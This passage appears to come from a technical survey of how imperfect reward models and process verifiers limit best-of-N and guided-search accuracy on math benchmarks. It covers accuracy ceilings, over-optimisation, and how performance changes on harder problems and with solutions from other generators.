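If the judge never makes a mistake, selected accuracy equals coverage, $1-(1-p)^N$, and approaches 100% as $N$ grows on any problem the generator can solve at all.

Now suppose that the judge accepts a correct solution with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and that the system returns one of the accepted solutions at random. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability $tp$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. With many samples the judge is almost certain to accept something, so accuracy tends to the correct share of what it accepts:

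$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact accuracy for every $N$. Writing $s=tp+f(1-p)$ for the chance that the judge accepts a sample, it is

$$A(N)=\frac{tp}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one solution. It grows with $N$ while the fraction in front stays the same, so under this rule accuracy levels off but never falls.

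Take a judge with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. Its ceiling is 90% on a problem with $p=0.5$ but only 32% on one with $p=0.05$, although its error rates are the same on both. The harder problem produces 19 wrong solutions for every correct one, so a judge that lets through a tenth of the wrong ones accepts more wrong solutions than correct ones. If the problems are also unfamiliar and the judge slips to $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, the ceilings drop to 80% and 17%. On the harder problem, accuracy develops like this:

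| Samples | Coverage | $t=0.9$, $f=0.1$ | $t=0.8$, $f=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 22.5% | 15.2% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 31.9% | 17.4% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

The effects of difficulty and of judge quality are easy to separate if the ceiling is written as odds (correct to wrong), because the odds are simply

$$\frac{t}{f}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

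A worse reward model shrinks the first factor, and harder problems shrink the second. To keep a 90% ceiling at $p=0.05$, the reward model would need $t/f=171$. If it accepts 90% of correct solutions, it can accept only about one in 190 wrong ones.

Real judges can be far from that. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.8. Asking more judges didn't help because they made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls slightly raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. On GPQA, wrong answers won a majority less often, and nine calls raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

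A test set mixes problems of different difficulty, and its ceiling is the average of the ceilings for the individual problems. If half the problems have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.05$, the first judge's ceiling is 61%. Putting the average success rate of 27.5% into the formula would give 77%, which is 16 points too high.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mix of easy and hard tasks in the same way. The mix matters most when a system keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. In the example above, 94% of the problems still open after five rejections are hard, and only 36% of the answers the judge eventually accepts on those open problems are right.

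A test with few samples can easily miss the ceiling. Iyengar proves that wrong acceptances lower accuracy by at most $Nf$, compared with an otherwise identical judge that rejects every wrong solution. For a judge with $f=0.01$, the loss at $N=8$ is at most 8 percentage points, even on a very hard problem where the judge's eventual ceiling is low.

### The top of the score range

In best-of-N, the score a candidate needs to be selected rises as $N$ grows. At large $N$, only the very highest scores determine the answer.

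Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work this out with the judge's ROC curve, which plots $t$ against $f$ for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that the judge accepts nothing, and ends where it accepts everything. For a single question, they prove that this curve and $p$ together fix the accuracy of best-of-N at every $N$. As $N$ grows, accuracy tends to

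$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-p)},$$

where $m$ is the slope of the curve at the origin. This is the earlier ceiling with $t/f$ measured only among the top scores. At $p=0.05$, a slope of 20 gives a limit of 51%. A slope of 1 gives 5%, the same as a single sample, and a smaller slope gives something worse than a single sample. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

The same work shows that if a higher score always means a solution is at least as likely to be correct, the ROC curve is concave and accuracy never falls as $N$ grows. Accuracy can fall only if solutions in some range of high scores are less likely to be correct than solutions with somewhat lower scores.

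It doesn't take many such solutions. Suppose that $p=0.2$ and that a judge gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of correct solutions | Share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0% | 1% |
| High | 80% | 10% |
| Low | 20% | 89% |

Best-of-N picks a correct solution 20% of the time with 1 sample, 56% with 8, 58% with 16, 40% with 64 and 9% with 256. Accuracy falls because one in a hundred wrong solutions has a feature that the judge overrates, and the judge picks such a solution whenever the samples include one. If those solutions scored low instead, accuracy would be 60% with 8 samples and 67% with 256.

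A standard ranking test would barely distinguish the flawed judge from the repaired one. Given a random correct solution and a random wrong one, the flawed judge scores the correct one higher 84% of the time and the repaired judge 85%, counting ties as half. This figure, the area under the ROC curve, and $p$ together determine the gain from the first sample to the second, but they reveal very little about the effect of the 256th. Accuracy also depends on the selection rule. If the flawed judge accepted every solution with a high or very high score and the system chose among them at random, accuracy would rise to about 65% and stay there.

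Dorner and colleagues state this as a theorem about extrapolation. For any judge whose accuracy tends to a limit below 100%, and any number of samples up to which someone has measured it, there are other judges that match the measured curve as closely as one likes but whose accuracy eventually goes to 0% or to 100%. A curve up to $N=16$ therefore can't establish what happens at 1,000 unless something else is known about the top scores. The theorem covers the worst possible judges, so it doesn't imply that real curves will go to either extreme.

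Their experiments show a milder version of this. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy with up to three samples, but their accuracy differed with more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3 verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with little compute but not with more. These verifiers were general language models that scored each solution from 0 to 10. The theorems also apply to PRMs, though, because best-of-N combines a PRM's step scores into a single number for each solution.

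They also prove that resampling until a score passes a fixed threshold reaches the same limit as best-of-N. If the ROC curve is concave, resampling does at least as well as best-of-N with the same average number of samples.

The highest-scored solutions can be more reliable than the average accepted solution in one subject and less reliable in another. Iyengar tried a score called Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, on the same Llama solutions. On MATH-500, picking the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for the accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

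Some changes in the scores are harmless. Best-of-N compares solutions to the same question, so a reward model that scores them all too high still ranks them correctly. Iyengar found that, with 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when the threshold was adjusted so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. The larger model's correct and wrong answers had both received higher scores, which would make a fixed threshold less reliable but would not affect best-of-N.

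Tests that pool solutions from many problems can overstate how well a verifier ranks solutions to the same problem. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found that a verifier's area under the curve was 0.79 when all the solutions were pooled but 0.75 within individual tasks. Part of the pooled score came from recognising which tasks were easy, which doesn't help the verifier choose among solutions to one task.

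### The best correct score against the best wrong one

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how wrong solutions can come to get the top scores. A pool of $N$ samples contains about $Np$ correct solutions and $N(1-p)$ wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct solutions exceeds the highest among the wrong ones.

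Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $N$ such scores is roughly

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The mean counts for the same amount at every $N$, whereas the contribution of the spread keeps growing. The group with the higher mean therefore has the advantage at first, and the group with the wider spread wins in the end. This gives four phases:

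| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Correct solutions | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Falls, then recovers towards 100% |
| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean still supplies the top-scoring solution at large $N$. The third row shows classic over-optimisation. The reward model scores correct solutions higher on average, but its scores for wrong ones vary so much that the top-scoring solution in a large pool is usually a wrong one that scored high by chance.

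Setting the two highest scores equal gives the number of samples at which the wrong solutions catch up:

$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{correct}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{correct}})^2}\right)$$

With a gap of 1.5 between the means and 0.5 between the spreads, $n^*=e^{4.5}$, or about 90 samples. If the gap between the means shrinks to 1.0, $n^*=e^{2}$, or about 7. So if a reward model's average preference for correct solutions is a third smaller on an unfamiliar problem, accuracy can peak at less than a tenth as many samples. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy peak at 400 samples on GSM8K, which would correspond to a gap between the means about 3.5 times the gap between the spreads.

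The formula only roughly estimates where accuracy peaks, partly because it ignores $p$. Suppose scores have a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1 for correct solutions, and a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.5 for wrong ones, and the system draws 100 samples. At $p=0.5$, the best of the 50 correct solutions scores about 3.7 on average and the best of the 50 wrong ones about 3.4. At $p=0.05$, the best of 5 correct solutions scores about 2.7 and the best of 95 wrong ones about 3.7. The formula puts the peak at 90 samples in both cases, but on the harder problem the best wrong solution is well ahead by then.

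PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so they don't fit the Gaussian assumption exactly. This is less of a problem for best-of-N because it uses only the ranking of the scores, and stretching them onto an unlimited scale (by taking log-odds, for example) leaves the ranking unchanged. Yano and colleagues also treat scores with a fixed maximum and scores with heavy tails, where extreme values are common. Best-of-N can still work with heavy tails as long as the correct solutions have the heavier tail.

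Even where accuracy keeps rising, it rises more slowly with an imperfect judge. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with $N$ when the checker is exact, but only as a power of $N$ when the scores are Gaussian. For example, if correct and incorrect solutions have the same mean score and the correct solutions' scores have a 20% wider spread, doubling the number of samples removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

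To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used solutions that Brown and colleagues had published, 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests. Six reward models scored the solutions, and the researchers simulated best-of-$N$ by drawing from the pools 1,000 times at each $N$.

Correct solutions had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases they had the higher mean while the wrong solutions had the wider spread, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall. Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising all the way to 8,192 samples:

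| Reward model | All problems, 32 samples | All problems, 8,192 samples | Reward-hacking cases, 32 samples | Reward-hacking cases, 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| RM-RB2, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The averages combine problems on which accuracy was rising with problems on which it was falling sharply. This suggests another explanation for the plateaus in earlier experiments, since a flat average can hide large gains and losses on individual problems. The theory also has limited practical importance here, because drawing 256 times as many samples still added 3 to 6 points overall. In many of the 71% of cases, accuracy presumably starts to fall only after 8,192 samples.

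The number of candidates at which accuracy starts to fall, $n^*$, depends heavily on the reward model. For GSM8K solutions from one Llama generator, $n^*$ calculated from the published means and variances is about 22 with the RAMO reward model and above $10^{16}$ with a Skywork model. Both figures assume that scores are Gaussian, which is often a poor approximation. In one check with RAMO, a Gaussian fitted the scores of correct solutions acceptably in only 47% of cases.

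All six reward models were general-purpose and scored whole responses, so these experiments don't show how often PRMs meet the condition for a fall. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) offers some evidence on that by analysing a simplified task in which the answer is a number. The generator draws $k$ guesses, and the reward model prefers guesses close to its own estimate. With a very large $k$, the selected guess almost equals that estimate, including any error in it. A moderate $k$ can do better, because selection removes some of the random scatter in the generator's guesses before the reward model's bias dominates. If the reward model is close enough to the truth, more samples always help, but if it is far off, there is a finite best $k$.

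In experiments on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at a finite number of candidates, $k$, when a general language model with a simple grading prompt scored the solutions. This test used a softened form of best-of-N that sometimes picks lower-scoring solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and ordinary best-of-N, accuracy rose almost steadily as $k$ grew. So accuracy doesn't have to fall when the PRM is good. But some of that PRM's training problems came from GSM8K, so the result isn't evidence about unfamiliar problems.

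### Guided search and the loss of every good path

In guided search, the reward model's errors can do harm at every step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) works out how this affects the chance of success.

They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. The PRM's score is the partial solution's true value plus a bounded bias and random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. They begin with a greedy search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. Let $V$ be the number of viable candidates, $W$ the number of non-viable ones, and $\Gamma$ the largest lead, before noise, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. For any cutoff $a$, the chance that the search keeps a non-viable candidate is at least

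$$\Phi(a)^{V}\,\Big[1-\Phi\big(a+\Gamma/\sigma\big)^{W}\Big],$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$. The first factor is the chance that none of the viable candidates gets an unusually lucky score. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets a score lucky enough to overcome its disadvantage.

The failure rate depends on the balance between the two groups. When $\Gamma$ is twice the noise, the best choice of $a$ gives a failure rate of about 0.15% with 16 viable and 16 non-viable candidates, but about 12% with 2 viable and 30 non-viable ones. The PRM is equally noisy in both cases, but a weak generator or a hard problem leaves few viable candidates and many non-viable ones that could score high by chance.

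Doubling both groups, to 4 viable and 60 non-viable candidates, lowers the theorem's guaranteed minimum from 12% to about 7%, but this doesn't show that widening the search makes results worse. The theorem is consistent with Yano and colleagues' phases, because Joo and Klabjan assume equal noise for both kinds of candidate, and with equal spreads the group with the higher mean eventually wins. A wider search would do harm only if the PRM scored bad steps more erratically than good ones or was biased in favour of the bad ones.

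Depth is a more serious problem. In this model, a search that has dropped every viable path can't recover, so the chance of surviving to the end is at most the product of the chances of surviving each step. If each step carries a 5% risk of losing every good path, then

$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\%$$

of searches survive 20 steps, and 13% survive 40. At a 1% risk per step, 82% survive 20 steps, but at 10% only 12% do. A small rise in the PRM's error rate on unfamiliar problems therefore costs much more in a long search than in a single ranking. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* makes the same observation, that seemingly harmless errors in a verifier can grow into catastrophic failures during generation.

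Beam search offers some protection. If the program keeps $w$ candidates, the search fails only when at least $w$ non-viable ones outscore all the viable ones. In the example with 2 viable and 30 non-viable candidates, keeping four instead of one reduces the lower bound on the failure rate from about 12% to 2%. These figures assume that the noise is independent across candidates, but four partial solutions that share a flawed idea could all receive the same undeserved high score. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge this and designed their own search method for such shared errors.

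Their model also assumes that noise never grows with depth. This seems reasonable for familiar problems, since the outcome becomes clearer as a solution nears its end, but it may be too optimistic if a long solution takes the PRM increasingly far from its training data. The model is too pessimistic for a generator that can spot and correct its own mistakes, because a wrong step is less likely to ruin its solution.

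### Guarantees that depend on familiar data

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, take another approach and ask how large a PRM's errors on new solutions can be. They measure the error as the difference between the PRM's score and a 0-or-1 label. Using a standard tool called a PAC-Bayes bound, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

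$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $P$ is a probability distribution over possible PRMs, fixed before training, and $Q$ is the distribution after training. Both errors are averages over $Q$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$. The bound tightens with more training examples and loosens as the KL term grows.

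The proof assumes that the training examples and the new data are independent draws from the same distribution of questions, solutions and labels. Harder questions, a different generator or a different subject each break this assumption, so the theorem no longer applies. At worst, the PRM's average error can grow by the share of probability that the old and new distributions don't have in common. For two subjects with no solutions in common, that share is 100%, so there is no guarantee about the error on the new subject.

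The bound is also too loose to be useful on familiar data. Song and colleagues suggest estimating the KL term from the number of non-zero parameters in the PRM. For a PRM with 7 billion non-zero parameters and 800,000 independent labels, their formula gives a bound of roughly 300 (with its unspecified constant set to 1), although the error can never exceed 1. A different choice of $P$, such as one centred on the model before fine-tuning, might give a much smaller bound. For now, the bound indicates only the direction in which more data moves the error.

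A second theorem connects the PRM's error to the accuracy of best-of-N. It assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and that the errors are independent and average out to zero. If $\gamma$ is the gap in true value between the best candidate and the runner-up, accuracy is at least

$$p_N\Big[1-\delta-(N-1)\,e^{-\gamma^2/(8\varepsilon^2)}\Big],$$

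where $p_N$ is the chance that the pool contains a good enough solution. The formula has the two opposing forces that run through all of these theories, since $p_N$ rises with $N$ while the penalty for misranking rises too. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the penalty is negligible even at 256 samples. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it wipes out the whole guarantee at 24 samples.

But this is a lower bound, so accuracy doesn't necessarily fall when the bound does. It also guarantees nothing in some of the easiest cases. If the pool contains two fully correct solutions, the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up is zero, even though either would be a fine choice.

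The step from the first theorem to the second is also weak, because the first limits the average error, while the second requires a limit on the error of every candidate in the pool. A PRM with an average error of 0.05 could be perfect on 95% of solutions and completely wrong on the other 5%. A pool of 64 would then contain about three solutions with completely wrong scores, and best-of-N would favour any that the PRM had overrated. Selection creates a kind of distribution shift, because the winning solution is not typical of the data used to measure the average error.

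According to Dorner and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also uses an average, the mean squared error between the reward model's score and the true reward, to bound the performance of best-of-N. Yano and colleagues describe this as a bound on regret, meaning how far the method falls short of the best achievable result. They say the bound explains over-optimisation as a trade-off between the gains from a larger $N$ and the damage from reward-model errors.

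The three-score judge from earlier shows why a small average error can greatly reduce accuracy. Its flaw affects 0.8% of all solutions, so with scores between 0 and 1 it adds at most 0.008 to the mean squared error. Yet the chance of at least one affected solution in the pool is 6% with 8 samples, 40% with 64 and 87% with 256. If affected solutions are twice as common on unfamiliar problems, the chance at 64 samples rises to 64%.

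## How much reward models lose on harder questions and on other models' solutions

Even a slightly worse PRM can lose most of the benefit of a large N, so it matters how much a PRM's judgments worsen on unfamiliar mathematics, and whether harder questions or solutions from unfamiliar models worsen them more.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, the set of annotated solutions that Lee and colleagues used to study recoveries, tests step judgments directly. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* describes the task, the model must either identify the earliest error or conclude that every step is correct. If $a$ is its accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on fully correct ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

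$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that accepts every solution has $a=0$ and scores zero. One that finds 30% of first errors and accepts 90% of correct solutions scores 45, while the ordinary average of the two rates is 60.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, list the scores of many models, including these:

| Model | Step labels used in training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
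|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered by a language-model judge | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a critic | – | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | – | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

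Every model does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B loses 16 points, while Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and the PRM800K model lose 24 each.

Checking steps seems to get harder as the mathematics does, whether or not the questions resemble the training data, so unfamiliar questions are probably not the main cause of these losses. Of the 24 points that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B loses, 18 are lost between GSM8K and MATH, and its training questions came from both. The PRM800K model does best on GSM8K, which supplied none of its step labels, and worse on MATH, which supplied all of them. GPT-4o loses 26 points, although it is a general model with no PRM training set for the questions to differ from.

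The training labels make a large difference, though. Of two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one trained on PRM800K labels leads the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels by 6 points on GSM8K and by 37 on Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd's sampled labels are less reliable on problems that the completer struggles with. ProcessBench also tests whether PRMs can judge the correctness of steps, which puts those that predict eventual success at a disadvantage.

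Zhu and colleagues report separate scores for correct and flawed solutions. From GSM8K to the harder Omni-MATH, the PRM800K model's acceptance of correct solutions fell from 95% to 86%, and the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error fell from about 53% to 30%. Its problem on hard questions was mainly with flawed solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B also got worse in both respects, and its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 83% to 42%.

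These drops overstate the damage to best-of-N in two ways. A PRM gets no credit on ProcessBench for flagging step 5 when the first error is in step 3, although a low score on either step could keep best-of-N from picking that solution. Many PRMs also need a cutoff to turn their scores into judgments of whether a step is correct. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes choosing the cutoff that gives the best F1 on the GSM8K part, following the benchmark's own procedure, while Jia and colleagues chose theirs on the MATH part. A cutoff that suits solutions to easy problems may fit solutions to hard ones badly. F1 then falls even if the PRM ranks the solutions as well as before, and best-of-N uses only the ranking.

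### Telling right solutions from wrong ones

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids both problems. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, measured it for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Their system has a small model write a solution step by step and a large model rewrite the steps that look wrong, so they needed to know whether the PRM still worked on AIME problems. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write full solutions and used the lowest step score as each solution's score:

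| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.936 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.895 |
| AIME | 0.840 |

The PRM still ranks AIME solutions far better than chance, which supports the optimistic view. When the system rewrote every step that the PRM scored below a cutoff, it closed 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models using 25% of the large model's usual tokens on MATH-500 and 43% on AIME. A more elaborate version, which treats PRM scores as noisy evidence and plans ahead, needed 18% and 28%. Its efficiency advantage over the cutoff was larger on AIME, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to noisier PRM scores on harder problems.

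But a reward model with an AUC of 0.84 can choose poorly from a large pool. The AUC means that a correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time, but to be picked in best-of-N it has to score higher than all the wrong ones. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves with equal spreads, and that only one of 32 solutions is correct. The correct solution then ranks first about 54% of the time with an AUC of 0.936 and about 28% of the time with an AUC of 0.840.

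The AUC also does not determine how accuracy changes as the pool grows. The three-score judge in the previous section had the same AUC, 0.84, but its accuracy eventually fell.

The AIME figure may also be too favorable, because Kapoor and colleagues pooled solutions to all the problems in each test set. Iyengar found that pooling modestly inflated a verifier's AUC on software tasks. The effect could be larger on AIME, where the 3-billion-parameter generator got only about 11% of the problems right, presumably the easier ones.

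### Showing the PRM similar problems

If unfamiliar questions or unfamiliar styles of solution are the trouble, examples might help. Zhu and colleagues built RetrievalPRM, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K that looks up labelled examples before it judges a step:

1. An encoder called Sentence-BERT turns each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
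2. The program finds the questions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd that are closest to the new one and adds the best matches, with their labelled solutions, to the PRM's input.
3. It then searches the solutions to a wider set of close matches for steps that resemble the step under judgment, and adds those too.

The question examples target question shift and the step examples target generator shift. Removing each in turn gave these F1 scores on ProcessBench:

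| Examples supplied | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Retrieval helped on every set. Zhu and colleagues report that its advantage grows with difficulty, which is true against the PRM800K model from the earlier table. But over their own PRM without retrieval, the gain was largest on GSM8K, the easiest set, at 9.0 points, compared with 6.4 on Omni-MATH, so retrieval widened the gap between the two sets from 14.7 to 17.3 points.

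A likely reason is that the example pool includes Math-Shepherd's questions, many of which come from GSM8K. The search can therefore find very close matches for grade-school problems but not for Olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, similar steps helped more than similar questions, perhaps because an Olympiad solution still contains routine algebra that has a match in the pool.

To illustrate question shift, Zhu and colleagues encoded questions from GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench and plotted the vectors in two dimensions, but they give no numerical distance. MATH and OlympiadBench lay closer to each other than to GSM8K. Yet the PRM800K model, whose labels all come from MATH, does best on GSM8K and much worse on OlympiadBench. This kind of similarity is evidently a poor guide to how well a PRM will perform, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that problems with similar wording can require different mathematics.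 Their only illustration of differences between solutions is the number puzzle described earlier.

### Solutions from another generator

ProcessBench scores can't isolate the effect of testing a PRM on solutions from a model it wasn't trained on. According to Zhu and colleagues, Qwen models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, so a PRM trained on PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions is tested on a different model's solutions at every level of difficulty, including on GSM8K, where it does best.

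*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the pairing of generator and PRM, combining two generators (Llemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) with two PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B). Each pair ran beam search on the same 50 MATH-500 questions, with a beam width of 4 and 8 final candidates. Accuracy is the average over 10 runs. The questions were of a familiar kind, so this comparison comes closer to testing generator shift alone.

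They also measured the uncertainty in each PRM's scores with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same step several times with a different random part of the PRM switched off each time. The scores should barely change if training has determined the answer, but vary more if the step is unlike anything in the training data.

The PRM's scores varied more when the generator's solutions differed from the PRM's training data, and Song, Ma and colleagues conclude that search accuracy dropped as this uncertainty rose. In one case, the Math-Shepherd PRM gave 0.85 to a Qwen step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative, so the search preferred the wrong step. Repeated scores typically differed from their average by about 0.18 for the wrong step (a variance of 0.032) and 0.03 for the correct one (a variance of 0.001).

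The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence than the variance. Llemma and Qwen2.5 differ in mathematical ability as well as style, so their search accuracy would differ even with a perfect PRM. Repeating the runs averages out sampling randomness, but the results still depend on which 50 questions were chosen, and each question is worth two percentage points.

The larger experiment, on all of MATH-500, gives little sign that the PRM and the generator need to come from the same family. With best-of-N, averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the Math-Shepherd PRM by 5.2 and 4.1 points with two Llama generators, and by 8.2, 2.2 and 1.9 points with three Qwen generators. With beam search, it led by about 13 points with both Llama generators and by 6 to 12 points with the Qwen ones. If a shared family mattered much, the Qwen PRM's lead should have been largest with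 the Qwen generators. The comparison is rough, because neither PRM is specialized for Llama's solutions and a better PRM improves accuracy less when the generator is already strong.

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests the opposite, in which changing the responses lowered a general reward model's accuracy more than changing the questions did. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when the researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, but only to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. However, random words are a much cruder change than another model's style, and a translated question is no harder than the original.

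Guided search can increase the accuracy lost to generator shift. Suppose that at each of $T$ steps, the candidates include an unfamiliar one with probability $\varepsilon$, the PRM then prefers the wrong candidate with probability at least $\rho$, and each such mistake lowers the chance of success by at least $\Delta$. Song, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected chance of success then falls by at least $T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$. With 10 steps, $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\rho=0.2$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the loss is at least 6 percentage points, and this bound doubles with 20 steps. The proof assumes that the PRM never errs on familiar steps, which the ProcessBench scores contradict, so the bound covers only the extra loss from unfamiliar steps and does not predict total accuracy.

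### Whether step benchmarks predict best-of-N results

Liu and colleagues compared six PRMs' ProcessBench scores with their results on MATH-500, using two generators, one based on Mistral and one on Qwen2.5. Each PRM chose answers from each generator with best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, making six tasks. PRMs with higher ProcessBench scores tended to choose better, but not consistently. Skywork-PRM-7B had only a moderate ProcessBench score but came first in four of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues also reported a rank correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench and best-of-N in Zhang and colleagues' results, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

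The experiment by Song, Ma and colleagues allows another check. The table sets ProcessBench scores beside average accuracy over their five generators and all budgets from 4 to 256:

| | Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1, MATH | 29.5 | 48.0 | 77.6 |
| Best-of-N, MATH-500 | 61.4% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Beam search, MATH-500 | 57.4% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
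| ProcessBench F1, Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 19.2 | 66.3 |
| Best-of-N, AIME 2024 | 10.7% | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| Beam search, AIME 2024 | 9.1% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

On MATH, the Qwen PRM leads the Skywork PRM by 30 points on ProcessBench but by less than one point in best-of-N. Its 48-point ProcessBench lead over the Math-Shepherd PRM shrinks to 4 points in best-of-N and 11 in beam search. Step accuracy probably matters more in beam search because the search acts on every step score. Beam search did better than best-of-N with the Qwen and Skywork PRMs but worse with the Math-Shepherd PRM.

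The Qwen PRM's very large lead on Omni-MATH problems gave it no visible advantage in best-of-N on AIME, partly because the smallest generators produced almost no correct solutions to choose from. The contest also has only 30 problems, and the three PRMs' results differ by about a third of a problem.

Benchmarks can predict best-of-N results better when they resemble the selection task. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests judgments of whole responses, reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average benchmark scores and their average best-of-N results. Scores on its mathematics questions predicted results on GSM8K and MATH especially well. The original RewardBench also tests whole responses, but Liu and colleagues cite rank correlations from −0.4 to 0.4 between its scores and best-of-N results. They recommend testing a PRM directly on the task it will perform. They also found that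 the ranking of PRMs changed with the model that generated the solutions.

### The part played by aggregation

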